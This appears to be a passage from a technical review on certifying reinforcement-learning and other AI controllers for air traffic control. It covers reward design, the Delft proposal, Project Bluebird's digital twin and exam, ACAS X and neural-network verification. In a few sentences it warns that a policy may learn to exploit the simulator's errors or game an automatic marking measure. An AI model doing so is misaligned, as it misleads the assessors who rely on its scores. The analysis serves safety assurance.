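Aziz and Wei set the penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at 100. A precaution that reduces the reward by 0.01 therefore raises the expected reward only if the NMAC it prevents would otherwise occur more than once in 10,000 episodes. A policy that ignores rarer hazards is optimizing the reward as specified.

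Raising the penalty to 100,000 corrects the preference but makes learning harder. The hazard then reduces the reward by an average of 0.01 per episode, with a standard deviation of 32, about 3,200 times the average. Estimating this average to within 10% takes a billion episodes, the same number that plain Monte Carlo simulation needs at this probability. Many training programs, including Aziz and Wei's, also cap the size of each update, so a penalty of 100,000 can't change the network a thousand times as much as a penalty of 100.

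The higher penalty also changes how the policy responds to ordinary risks. A conflict with a one-in-1,000 chance of an NMAC would carry an expected penalty of 100 points. With Carvell and colleagues' penalty of 1.65 points per instruction, the policy would give up to 60 instructions to remove that risk.

### What the remedies distort

The simplest remedy is to simulate the hazard more often, for example in one episode out of 100. This affects the policy's preferences in the same way as multiplying the penalty by 100,000, but the change doesn't appear in the reward. As with an oversampled dataset, the system may learn to take needless precautions.

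Importance weights can correct this. If each oversampled case counts for 10⁻⁵ of a case, the average cost returns to its true value, and about 10,000 episodes are enough to estimate it to within 10%. But choosing the weights again requires knowing the hazard's true probability.

Li and colleagues instead made training harder in stages, increasing the number of other aircraft from 3 to 36 and the required separation from 4.5 to 10 kilometres. They credit the same 59% reduction in near mid-air collisions to these stages in one place and to their whole method in another, so the effect of the stages alone is unclear. A policy trained on constant conflict might also turn aircraft unnecessarily in light traffic.

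Constrained RL separates safety from the reward. Imrie and colleagues describe the usual form, in which training maximises the reward J_R while keeping an expected cost J_C, such as the number of losses of separation per episode, below a limit d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Training often maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d) and raises the weight λ for as long as the policy exceeds the limit d. The designer states an acceptable rate instead of guessing a penalty, which is much closer to how aviation sets targets. But the limit applies to an average. If severe storms occur in one episode out of 1,000, a limit of one loss of separation per 1,000 episodes permits a policy that loses separation once in every storm and never in other weather. A hazard that never occurs in training also has no effect on the weight.

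Risk-sensitive objectives give more weight to bad outcomes. One version penalises the variance of the total reward, but this also penalises unusually good episodes and can favour a policy that delays everybody by the same amount. Another maximises the average reward over the worst 1% of episodes. In the example above, this lowers the necessary penalty from 100,000 to 1,000, because the hazard is 100 times more common among those episodes. But training then uses only 1% of its data, and the resulting policy may give worse service in the other 99% of episodes.

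Designers can also block dangerous states altogether, either in training or with a run-time shield that overrides the policy. But a policy that never comes within 5 miles of another aircraft in training cannot learn there how to recover from a loss of separation. If a radar error or a late turn causes one in service, the policy will be operating in a situation that was absent from its training.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

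A policy's output can vary even if its weights are frozen before approval. Li and colleagues' policy starts every decision from random noise, so the same traffic can lead to different instructions. Developers would have to control that randomness or repeat tests enough times to cover it.

A policy that learns in service could adapt to real winds, crews and traffic, and so depend less on the simulator. But it would have to learn by trial and error, which sometimes means giving a real aircraft an instruction that the policy rates as second best. Each version would also have little evidence behind it. If the policy in a one-sector trial changed every week, each version would have about 2,500 flight hours, and a week without a collision would support only an upper limit of 1.2 × 10⁻³ collisions per flight hour.

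*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) proposes a middle course for learned systems in general. Developers would monitor a deployed model, use the operational data to re-evaluate and improve it, and then release a new version, so assessors would at least have a fixed version to examine each time. With RL, each release would come from another training run with a partly random outcome, so most of the old test results would not carry over. The operational data would also contain few of the rare hazards on which the policy most needs training.

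### The Delft proposal

No agreed standard covers these problems yet, and EUROCAE's analysis of what its standard lacks for RL is not due until 2027. The most detailed proposal comes from Delft University of Technology. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) sorts RL systems into four levels by how critical and how autonomous they are. Level D covers systems whose failures would have minor consequences that a human operator can handle, and level A covers systems whose failures could kill many people. Each level adds requirements to those below it, and an applicant who is unsure which level applies uses the higher one.

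| Subject | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network policy | Examples of successful decisions | Use only in combinations of state and action that tests have covered |
| Training environment | A declaration that it fairly represents operations | A safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, with all uncertainties identified and tested |
| Controlled aircraft | A declaration that the simulated aircraft is a fair match | Training with real data from the aircraft, and limits on control if it performs unexpectedly |
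| Actions | No forbidden actions in the most common states | No forbidden actions or temporarily bad states, plus safeguards and contingency plans |
| Hazards | A declaration of robustness in a fair number of cases | Tests of every operating range and worst case, plus safeguards that predict hazards |
| Updates | A declaration that existing functions still work | A new certification after any change |

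The proposal calls for separate evidence about the simulator, the aircraft and the actions, which suits RL better than a list of dataset requirements, but it has weaknesses in practice. For example, a system that issues clearances on its own would surely be at level A, yet Ribeiro and colleagues' overview lists published work on "autonomous air traffic control" with the lower of two autonomy ratings.

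The level A rule on tested combinations is also hard to interpret. Carvell and colleagues' policy receives ten continuous numbers as input, so exactly the same state will almost never occur twice. Somebody has to decide how similar a new state must be to a tested one to count as tested, as with the cells of an ODD.

No one can prove that "all" uncertainties have been identified, just as no one can prove that a hazard list is complete. The ban on temporarily bad states may also exclude normal practice. Controllers often turn one aircraft to pass behind another, which can mean pointing it at the other's present position for a while. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe states are difficult to define and that blocking them limits what a policy can learn. Their requirements also include no failure rates, so two authorities could reach different decisions about the same evidence.

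The rule on updates is much clearer, and it exists because retraining an RL system to fix one fault can change its decisions in unrelated states. Following it would be expensive, since a level A developer who retrained to remove one failure would have to go through certification again.

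## Testing AI controllers in a simulated copy of UK airspace

Most of the problems with RL trace back to the simulator, because the policy is trained there and most of the evidence for approving it comes from there. Project Bluebird is the most detailed public attempt to show that such a simulator is good enough, and to examine AI controllers in it the way human trainees are examined. Its partners are NATS, which runs the UK's en route air traffic control; the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI; and the University of Exeter.

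The project calls its AI controllers "agents", whether they learned their behaviour or follow written rules. NATS's *Project Bluebird* presents them as a possible source of advice for human controllers, but in simulation they choose instructions and carry them out. For this reason, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, place them between EASA's levels 2 and 3.

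### A digital twin of London's upper airspace

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real system, built from that system's own data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes Bluebird's twin of the airspace that NATS controls from its London Area Control Centre. This airspace starts at 19,500 feet and has 32 sectors, which NATS combines into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on demand. The data cover more than 20 million flights since 2016 and include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions, weather, and agreements between sectors.

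The twin can replay recorded traffic, simulate it, or do both at once. A user picks a sector for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded tracks until they come under the agent's control, and from then on the twin simulates them. This gives the agent a realistic flow of arriving traffic, but the recorded aircraft can't react to the agent. If it sends an aircraft into the next sector three minutes early, the recorded traffic there stays on its recorded tracks, whereas a real controller would have made room. Some conflicts beyond the boundary may therefore be artificial. People can also control the neighbouring sectors in the twin, which would solve this problem but limits a test to real time.

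Agents receive only the forecast wind, while the simulated aircraft fly in a different wind field. A simple pilot model delays each instruction, and users can make it simulate pilots misunderstanding some instructions.

### Modelling climbs and descents

Controllers do not know how fast an aircraft will climb, partly because they do not know how heavy it is. The industry's standard model, EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), calculates the rate from an energy balance. Without a correction for air temperature, it is

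climb rate = f × (thrust − drag) × true airspeed / (mass × g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is the share of the spare energy that goes into height rather than speed. Suppose a 65-tonne airliner flies at 230 metres per second, its thrust exceeds its drag by 20,000 newtons, and f is 1. It climbs at about 1,420 feet per minute. If it is 10% heavier, it climbs at about 1,290 feet per minute, and after five minutes it is about 650 feet lower than expected, roughly two-thirds of the vertical separation minimum.

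BADA gives one path for each type of aircraft in given conditions. Bluebird's model keeps the energy balance but makes some of its inputs random. For a descent, the drag at altitude h is

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ(h) is the average for that aircraft type, each φ is a common pattern of deviation from the average, and the weights α are drawn at random from a distribution fitted to recorded flights. Airspeed is modelled in the same way, and for climbs the model uses thrust instead of drag. Each draw of the weights produces a different flight path, and the energy balance keeps the path physically plausible.

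Pepper and colleagues tested the model on descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in the airspace, because descent is the hardest phase to predict. When the model predicted a single average path, its mean error was 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in descent rate, compared with 23 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for BADA. This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute would still eliminate the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation in under two minutes if it lasted. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues give July to September 2019 as the training period. If some of the same flights were in both, the comparison makes the model look more accurate than it is.

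The team also checked whether the random paths vary as much as real ones, using flights kept out of training. They used two measures:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the time taken to reach the bottom of a descent it was 0.158, so at some point the share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points between simulation and reality.
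- The Wasserstein distance is the average shift needed to turn one distribution into the other. It was 32 seconds.

Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for either measure. They judge the model by whether the distributions look similar and whether each version improves on the last. This is reasonable for a research tool, but it means no result would yet count as a failure.

Both measures are also insensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose one real descent in 10,000 takes ten minutes longer than any in the simulation. Leaving it out changes the first measure by at most 0.0001 and the second by about 0.06 seconds. The team excludes emergencies and military and police flights from the data, and trains the descent model only on aircraft descending faster than 500 feet per minute. These choices are sensible for modelling normal traffic, but they remove some of the cases that matter most to a safety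 argument.

### Fast simulation and generated scenarios

The twin runs at about 10 times real speed for the whole London area, 50 times for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. At 50 times real speed, with 15 aircraft in the sector, one computer simulates 750 flight hours every hour. A thousand computers could therefore produce the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour in about five and a half months. A large organisation could afford that, so the twin's accuracy limits what such a test could show more than its speed does.

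Recorded traffic contains few unusual situations, so the team also uses large language models to write scenarios. Software represents a sector as a grid of points 20 nautical miles apart, and the user asks for a certain number of aircraft, routes and interactions. Keane and colleagues tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, with 2 to 30 aircraft in ten artificial sectors. They required a perfect score. GPT-5 came close without help, and reached it after a program pointed out its errors and let it try again. More complicated requests, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path, are hard to check automatically, so the team plans to have human controllers rate the results.

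A perfect score shows that a scenario matches the request, but somebody still has to think of requesting the dangerous combination. The grid is also four times as coarse as the separation minimum, so the request does not fix the exact geometry of a conflict. Scenarios written to order have no natural frequency, so an agent's failures in them do not give a failure rate. Users have to set up radio failures, airspace incursions and cabin decompressions by hand because the automatic process does not yet include them.

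### The assurance case for the twin

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a main claim to evidence through smaller claims and states the assumptions behind each one. Keane and colleagues' main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, training and testing agents. They divide the argument into four parts.

| Part of the twin | Compared with | Example of a check |
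|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | Are there long gaps in an aircraft's radar track? |
| Virtual airspace | The input data | Does every recorded aircraft appear in the replay? |
| Trajectory predictor | The replay | Does it predict descents better than BADA? |
| Connection to agents | Controllers' working standards | Do instructions arrive within one six-second radar update? |

Each part depends on the earlier ones. An assessor who is 95% sure of each part, given the earlier ones, is only 81% sure of all four.

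Working through the argument reveals faults in the data and the twin. The operational records sometimes list "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The team corrects these records by using radar to measure how long the pilot waited. The twin can't yet represent holding patterns or instructions that depend on a condition, and it treats "speed 250 knots or greater" as "speed 250 knots". Keane and colleagues describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet, and they do not claim to have assured the twin.

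The clearest thresholds are for the twin's copy of the exercises at NATS's training college. For each of the 31 practice exercises, the team had 32 recorded runs by trainees on the college's simulator. They gave the twin the same instructions at the same times and measured how far each aircraft was from its position in the original run. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation minima, because smaller errors would be unlikely to change which aircraft come into conflict. The average errors were well below both limits in all 31 exercises.

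In the three exam exercises, an average can hide individual aircraft that exceeded the limits. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) also counted these aircraft in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

| Exam exercise | Recorded runs | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 NM | 10 ft | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 NM | 32 ft | 2.1% |
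| 3 | 12 | 0.17 NM | 37 ft | 7.9% |

Exercise 3 had the smallest average horizontal error but the most aircraft beyond the limits. The team checked these aircraft by hand and concluded that none had created or removed a conflict. Pepper and colleagues give only averages for the 31 practice exercises, so individual aircraft may have exceeded the limits there too. Errors within the limits can also add up. Two aircraft that are each 2.4 miles out of place, in opposite directions, may be almost 5 miles closer together than they should be.

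These comparisons are all between one simulator and another. They support the claim that agents take much the same exam as trainees, but they are not evidence that the exam resembles real traffic.

### Machine Basic Training

The exam comes from the first course that NATS gives its trainee controllers, which lasts five months and follows requirements set by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. Controllers and instructors adapted the course into Machine Basic Training in 15 workshops. Agents control a fictional sector called Medway. They can practise on about 30 exercises any number of times, then take an exam of three 30-minute exercises that were not in the practice set.

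An instructor watches each run and marks the candidate on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", in four areas: safety, controlling (steering aircraft effectively), planning, and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). A certified assessor then reads the reports on all three runs and grades each area as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area, but there is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a repeated one may.

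The standard for safety is stricter than avoiding losses of separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no more. Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb and will cross the path of another at 33,000 feet in three minutes. At 1,500 feet per minute, it will pass 1,500 feet above the other aircraft, so a straightforward prediction shows no conflict. But if it climbs at only 1,000 feet per minute, the two will be at the same altitude when they cross. A trainee should therefore stop the climb at 32,000 feet until the two aircraft have passed each other.

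The machine version is easier than the human one in some respects. It leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's response to mistakes. Agents do not have to handle aircraft without working transponders or negotiate with neighbouring sectors to resolve conflicts, and the examiners can switch off the wind. The exercises also use the college's aircraft model, which lacks the random variation in climbs and descents that the team built into the main twin.

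To test whether instructors mark consistently, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues had at least seven instructors mark each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is far better than chance, and instructors were as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees. But one instructor's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's, so a single report depends partly on who wrote it.

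### How the agents did

Two agents have taken the exam in the published trials, and neither uses RL. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. Falcon plans each aircraft's route and altitudes with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate plans at random and keeps the best. Both took the exam in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August.

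| Agent and date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

No agent has passed. In its account for CANSO, the project acknowledges the first failures and adds that "a pass or fail wasn't the aim".

The safety grades are the most informative result because they reflect faults that counting losses of separation, as most of the RL studies do, would have missed. Neither agent lost separation, but the assessor failed Falcon because it had repeatedly left separation to chance. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, or about one fault every 13 minutes if they cover one round of three exercises.

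Some other faults were easier to fix. In January, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit altitude, and one of these errors affected two other sectors. Its developers then made it detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, and in August every aircraft left at the right altitude. The developers had read the assessor's comments, so if the August exam reused January's exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. The college has 12 versions of its assessment, so a retest could use a new one.

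Falcon may also have lost marks because its plans were unfamiliar. It searches for the most efficient plan, while instructors expect orderly, repeatable techniques. An unusual plan can be safe, but a controller supervising an agent needs to recognise what it is doing, so marking for familiarity is fair.

### What action-stacking changed

An RL agent faces an extra obstacle in such an exam, because policies that make many small corrections do not give instructions the way controllers do. Carvell and colleagues addressed this with action-stacking, their program for merging bursts of identical turns. It also combined fifteen separate 1,000-foot climbs into one clearance.

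The alternative to stacking is to let the policy choose large turns directly, which requires 37 actions for two aircraft instead of five. On navigation alone, the two methods needed a similar number of instructions per episode, 7.2 with stacking and 6.3 without. When the policies also had to keep the aircraft apart, the one with 37 actions lost separation in 9 of 100 episodes and gave an average of 126 instructions, compared with 1 loss and 81 instructions for the stacked policy. If the two were equally safe, a difference in losses this large would occur only about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared only one trained network of each kind, so the random seeds may explain part of the difference.

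Stacking makes the policy's instructions sound like a controller's, but the policy still does not manage traffic as a controller would. An instructor would be unlikely to accept so many instructions to two aircraft in half an hour. The policy has also handled only two aircraft at a single altitude, whereas Medway requires climbs and descents. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a future trial, describes an RL agent that has passed Machine Basic Training, but the pass is part of the imagined scenario.

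### What a pass would show

Passing three exercises would be very weak statistical evidence, because an agent that fails 63% of such exercises still has a 5% chance of passing three in a row. If an agent passed 36 out of 36, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 8% per exercise. With ten aircraft in the sector at a time, those 36 exercises would contain 180 flight hours. If no collision occurred in them, the upper limit under the 3/n rule would still be one collision per 60 flight hours, about 11 million times the present rate for jets.

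Human trainees also pass on the basis of very few exercises. NATS is right to accept this, because the exam is a small part of the evidence about them and leads only to the next stage of training. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* puts the whole process at three years, and trainees spend part of that time handling live traffic under supervision. The college can also check whether the exam predicts good controlling by looking at how earlier graduates turned out, but AI agents have no later careers to check their marks against.

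Examiners can also assume that trainees know many things the exam never tests. A trainee who has never seen a radar display freeze still knows that airliners do not stop in mid-air, and can infer that something is wrong with the display. Carvell and colleagues' RL policy learned nothing in training that would let it detect a radar failure when its traffic data stop changing. Hawk could not detect the failure either, unless somebody had written a rule for this case.

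People also learn from their mistakes. According to NATS's *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026), assessors choosing trainees give candidates feedback between runs and watch how they respond, because they are looking for learning potential as well as current skill. A frozen policy cannot learn from feedback, and retraining it may also change decisions that the feedback was not about.

Copying an agent makes its mistakes more serious. A human controller's colleagues in other sectors probably do not share that controller's blind spots, but if NATS installed the same policy in 15 sectors, all 15 would have the same ones.

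An instructor can also ask a trainee to explain a decision. Rob Procter reports in *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (Stuff, 2026) that the project has found ways for agents to show which aircraft they are taking into account and why. Hawk can do this fairly simply by displaying the rule it used. For a neural network, the explanation usually comes from a separate analysis and may not give the real reason for the decision.

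One large advantage of agents as exam candidates is that they can take thousands of exercises without getting tired. To support a claim that an agent makes no more than one serious fault per 10,000 exercises, it would have to complete about 30,000 without a fault. One computer could simulate those 15,000 hours of traffic in about 300 hours, while an instructor watching at normal speed would need about nine working years.

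Marking is therefore the limiting factor, and the team is developing automatic measures to help with it. One checks whether aircraft would stay separated without further instructions, allowing for uncertainty about how they will fly. If its results matched instructors' marks on a few hundred runs, developers could plausibly use it to mark the rest. They would then have to keep the measure out of the RL agent's reward, because a policy trained on it may learn to score well in ways that an instructor would reject.

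Outsiders can check only part of this work. Project Bluebird has released *BluebirdATC*, an open-source digital twin with environments for training RL agents, but the college's exercises are confidential. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues plan to publish an equivalent set, which would let other laboratories compare their agents on the same task. But developers could train on the published exercises, so NATS would still need hidden ones for any exam it relied on.

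### What deployment would still require

The project's researchers are clear that their agents are not ready for real traffic. Pepper and colleagues write that live use would need "substantial technical validation and regulatory effort" beyond the scope of their work. Keane and colleagues list some of what is missing:

- stricter thresholds for the twin's accuracy
- a search for ways in which the system can fail, with a description of each
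- measures of how large the errors get in the worst cases, instead of averages
- tests at the edges of the conditions in which the system is safe

They also ask whether the twin and an agent can be assured separately. They assume so in their present argument, but concede that the combination may behave in ways that neither part does alone. The concern is greatest for RL, because a policy may have learned to rely on the twin's errors, and doing so would raise its score in an exam run in the same twin.

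The project planned to run a shadow trial next, in 2026. Aerospace America describes a plan to give an agent live information about real aircraft, and Silicon UK reports that researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. The agent would not control any aircraft, and several years of operational trials would follow before any automated system entered service. The case study of the imagined trial notes that the UK has no established route for approving RL for live use.

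A shadow trial would test the agent on things that the exam cannot, such as late or missing data. But it can't show how the agent's own decisions would have turned out. If the agent chooses to turn an aircraft at 10:00 and the controller does not, by 10:05 the agent is responding to traffic that its turn would have prevented. Researchers can use the twin to simulate what would have happened after the turn, but the result is only as reliable as the twin.

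## Formal proofs, run-time monitors and human fallback

Aviation authorities have already accepted ACAS X, a system whose advice comes from optimisation instead of hand-written rules. The FAA began formal research on it in 2009, and the airliner version, ACAS Xa, became acceptable under European law in 2025. Its history shows how much evidence regulators wanted, even though its task is far narrower than controlling a sector.

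### How dynamic programming produces the advice

ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb, descend, level off or limit their vertical speed. Its model uses much the same five variables as VerticalCAS, the research system in the coverage study by Stefani and colleagues. Katz and colleagues explain that one of these variables, the time left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, keeps the problem small by representing the whole horizontal geometry, which vertical advice cannot change.

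The designers wrote down the transition probabilities. In their model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot has the same chance of starting to respond each second. If that chance is 20%, the average delay is five seconds, but 11% of pilots have still not responded after ten. TCAS assumes a delay of exactly five seconds. The model assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

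Dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each state s and advisory a, it computes the expected total cost:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost, T is the transition probability, the sum covers every possible next state s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′.

Suppose a near mid-air collision (NMAC) carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10 (both numbers are invented). In one state just before a possible collision, giving no advisory leads to an NMAC 40% of the time, so the expected penalty is 400. A climb advisory reduces the chance to 10%, which brings the expected penalty down to 10 + 100 = 110, so the system advises a climb. One step earlier, the aircraft have a 5% chance of drifting into that state and otherwise pass safely. The expected penalty for waiting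 is therefore 5% of 110, or 5.5, while an immediate advisory carries a penalty of at least 10, so the system waits.

The real logic behaves similarly. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it may delay an alert until it is clearer which will end up higher. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that this delay surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. Their model needed up to 10 million states. The possible paths through it outnumber the particles in the universe, but the method reuses results it has already computed, so one processor produced the table, which took up about 300 MB, in about ten minutes.

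In flight, the system represents its uncertainty about both aircraft as a set of weighted samples. Once a second, it looks up each advisory's penalty for every sample, averages the penalties across the samples and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

The method works only for small problems, far smaller than a sector with 15 aircraft. Corteguera (2020) points out that it requires designers to divide continuous variables into steps and to treat horizontal and vertical movement separately.

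### Tuning, testing and approval

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine versions of the system, which had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. The optimisation was quick, but choosing the costs took 15 months. The first three versions gave fewer alerts overall but more of the disruptive kind that tell a pilot to climb or descend. In response, the team raised the cost of alerts and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised and current climb rates. The last version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, and halved the NMACs that the system itself induced.

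The quality of the advice still depended on the model. An earlier version gave over a third more advisories than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the model did not include such approaches. The designers could identify the missing assumption and later developed a separate table for these operations.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) then repeated the comparison with a European encounter model, simulating encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or 400 years of world jet traffic. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS if both pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% safer if only one did. It also gave about 60% fewer advisories. TCAS did better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system. The American study had found a 59% reduction in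 risk, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the version tested and the encounters simulated.

Flight tests in ordinary traffic, by contrast, showed whether ACAS Xa's alerts were acceptable in real operations. After the scripted encounters, the system flew across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and tracking.

Approval then took several more steps. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published performance standards, including EUROCAE (2023), that contain the logic as computer code. An FAA order set out what manufacturers must build. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made ACAS Xa an additional way to meet the international requirement, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) did the same in EU law. EASA noted that ACAS Xa was the only ACAS X variant shown equivalent to TCAS in European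 airspace, so the versions for drones could not share its approval.

The United States may go further. After the 2025 collision near Washington, accident investigators at the NTSB (2026) recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a bill that would first set up a committee to study the requirement. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that in November House and Senate lawmakers agreed on several safety reforms but were still negotiating the military provisions.

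### How deep reinforcement learning differs

ACAS X and a deep RL controller can both be based on an MDP, but an assessor has very different things to examine in each.

| | ACAS Xa | Deep RL controller |
|---|---|---|
| Model of traffic | Explicit transition probabilities | A simulator that training samples |
| Result | A table of costs | The weights of a neural network |
| Repeating the process | Gives the same table | Gives a different policy with each random seed |
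| Task | Usually one other aircraft, for about a minute | A whole sector, for hours |
| Existing system to beat | TCAS | Human controllers |

The table helps most after something has gone wrong. An engineer who finds a bad advisory can read the costs behind it and trace them back to an assumption in the model, which isn't possible with a network's weights. The table is less useful for finding failures in advance, because nobody can review 10 million states by eye. Adaptive stress testing found failures in ACAS X even though every entry was open to inspection.

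The last row of the table may matter just as much to a regulator. Engineers could run TCAS and ACAS X through millions of identical encounters and require the newer system to perform better. An AI controller has no equally precise standard to beat, because engineers cannot run a human controller through that many encounters.

### Proofs about neural networks

The tables for ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, take up several gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons, to imitate an early version. Each network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories. The system picks the one with the lowest score.

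These networks became the standard test for programs that prove facts about neural networks. Each neuron computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so it is either off or linear. A toy network with two neurons shows how a proof uses this:

y = max(0, x − 2) + max(0, 3 − x)

Suppose the task is to prove that y is at least 1 for every x from 0 to 5. Testing can't check infinitely many values, but a proof can cover them all with three cases. Below 2, the first neuron is off and y = 3 − x, which is more than 1. Between 2 and 3, both neurons are on and y is exactly 1. Above 3, the second neuron is off and y = x − 2, which is again more than 1.

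A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Reluplex, an algorithm Stanford researchers published in 2017, made such proofs practical by treating a neuron's on and off cases separately only when the calculation required it. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the same ten properties, which give 186 problems across the 45 networks.

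A typical property is that the network never announces "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The Reluplex paper defined "close ahead" as 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost exactly head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Two such aircraft would meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to prevent the collision. The proof is a good check for gross errors, but it provides almost no evidence that the aircraft would miss each other.

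When a property is false, the method presented in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) can stop as soon as it finds a violation. An assessor would also want to know how likely the violation is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on that probability for a given distribution of inputs. One of the methods used for comparison in that paper timed out on every ACAS Xu case, although these networks are tiny by current standards.

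Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check the software itself. They worked best on single layers and functions, but solved fewer than 10% of the problems involving whole networks.

Another approach is to prove that the network agrees with the table. A design called a Safety Net divides the inputs into boxes along the table's grid lines. A verification tool checks whether the network could give advice in each box that the table would not, and the system keeps an extract of the table covering any box where this is possible. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a version whose network agreed with the table 95.4% of the time and took up 122 MB, while the extract took up 162 kB. This design guarantees advice as good as the table's, but it does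 not correct any mistakes in the table.

Engineers can also avoid the network by storing the table as a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, which allows exact checks (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). Neither option helps with a deep RL controller, because it has no approved table to compare with or compress.

### From one output to a whole flight

A network can satisfy a property at every moment and still cause a collision. For example, the property might be that the network never announces "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is ahead. A network that alternates between "turn left" and "turn right" every second satisfies this property, but the aircraft flies more or less straight into the other one.

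Closed-loop verification therefore includes the movement of the aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) does this for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS. The method divides the possible situations into small cells and finds every advisory the network could give in each. It then works out which cells the aircraft could reach a moment later, and repeats. For both systems, no reachable cell contained an NMAC, so both are safe under the assumptions of the proof.

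In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to find starting points from which the early ACAS Xu networks' advice would lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and another aircraft that flew straight, so neither noisy data nor slow pilots can explain the collisions. Five years of earlier proofs about single outputs had not settled whether the networks prevented collisions.

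Closed-loop proofs are still limited to small problems, usually two aircraft for about a minute. Small uncertainties grow at every step. If the region an aircraft might occupy widens by 1% per step, it is 1.5 times as wide after 40 steps and 20 times as wide after 300, the number of steps in the half-hour episodes Carvell and colleagues used to train their controller. The possible positions of two aircraft will then overlap even if the policy always keeps them apart, and the proof will fail without showing whether the policy is safe.

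### Monitors and simpler rules

If nobody can prove that a policy is safe, designers can check it while it runs, which is called run-time assurance. A monitor examines each proposed instruction and the current conditions. If the instruction looks dangerous, or the traffic has left the operational design domain (ODD), the system switches to a simpler rule that engineers have verified. The assurance argument then depends mainly on the monitor and the rule.

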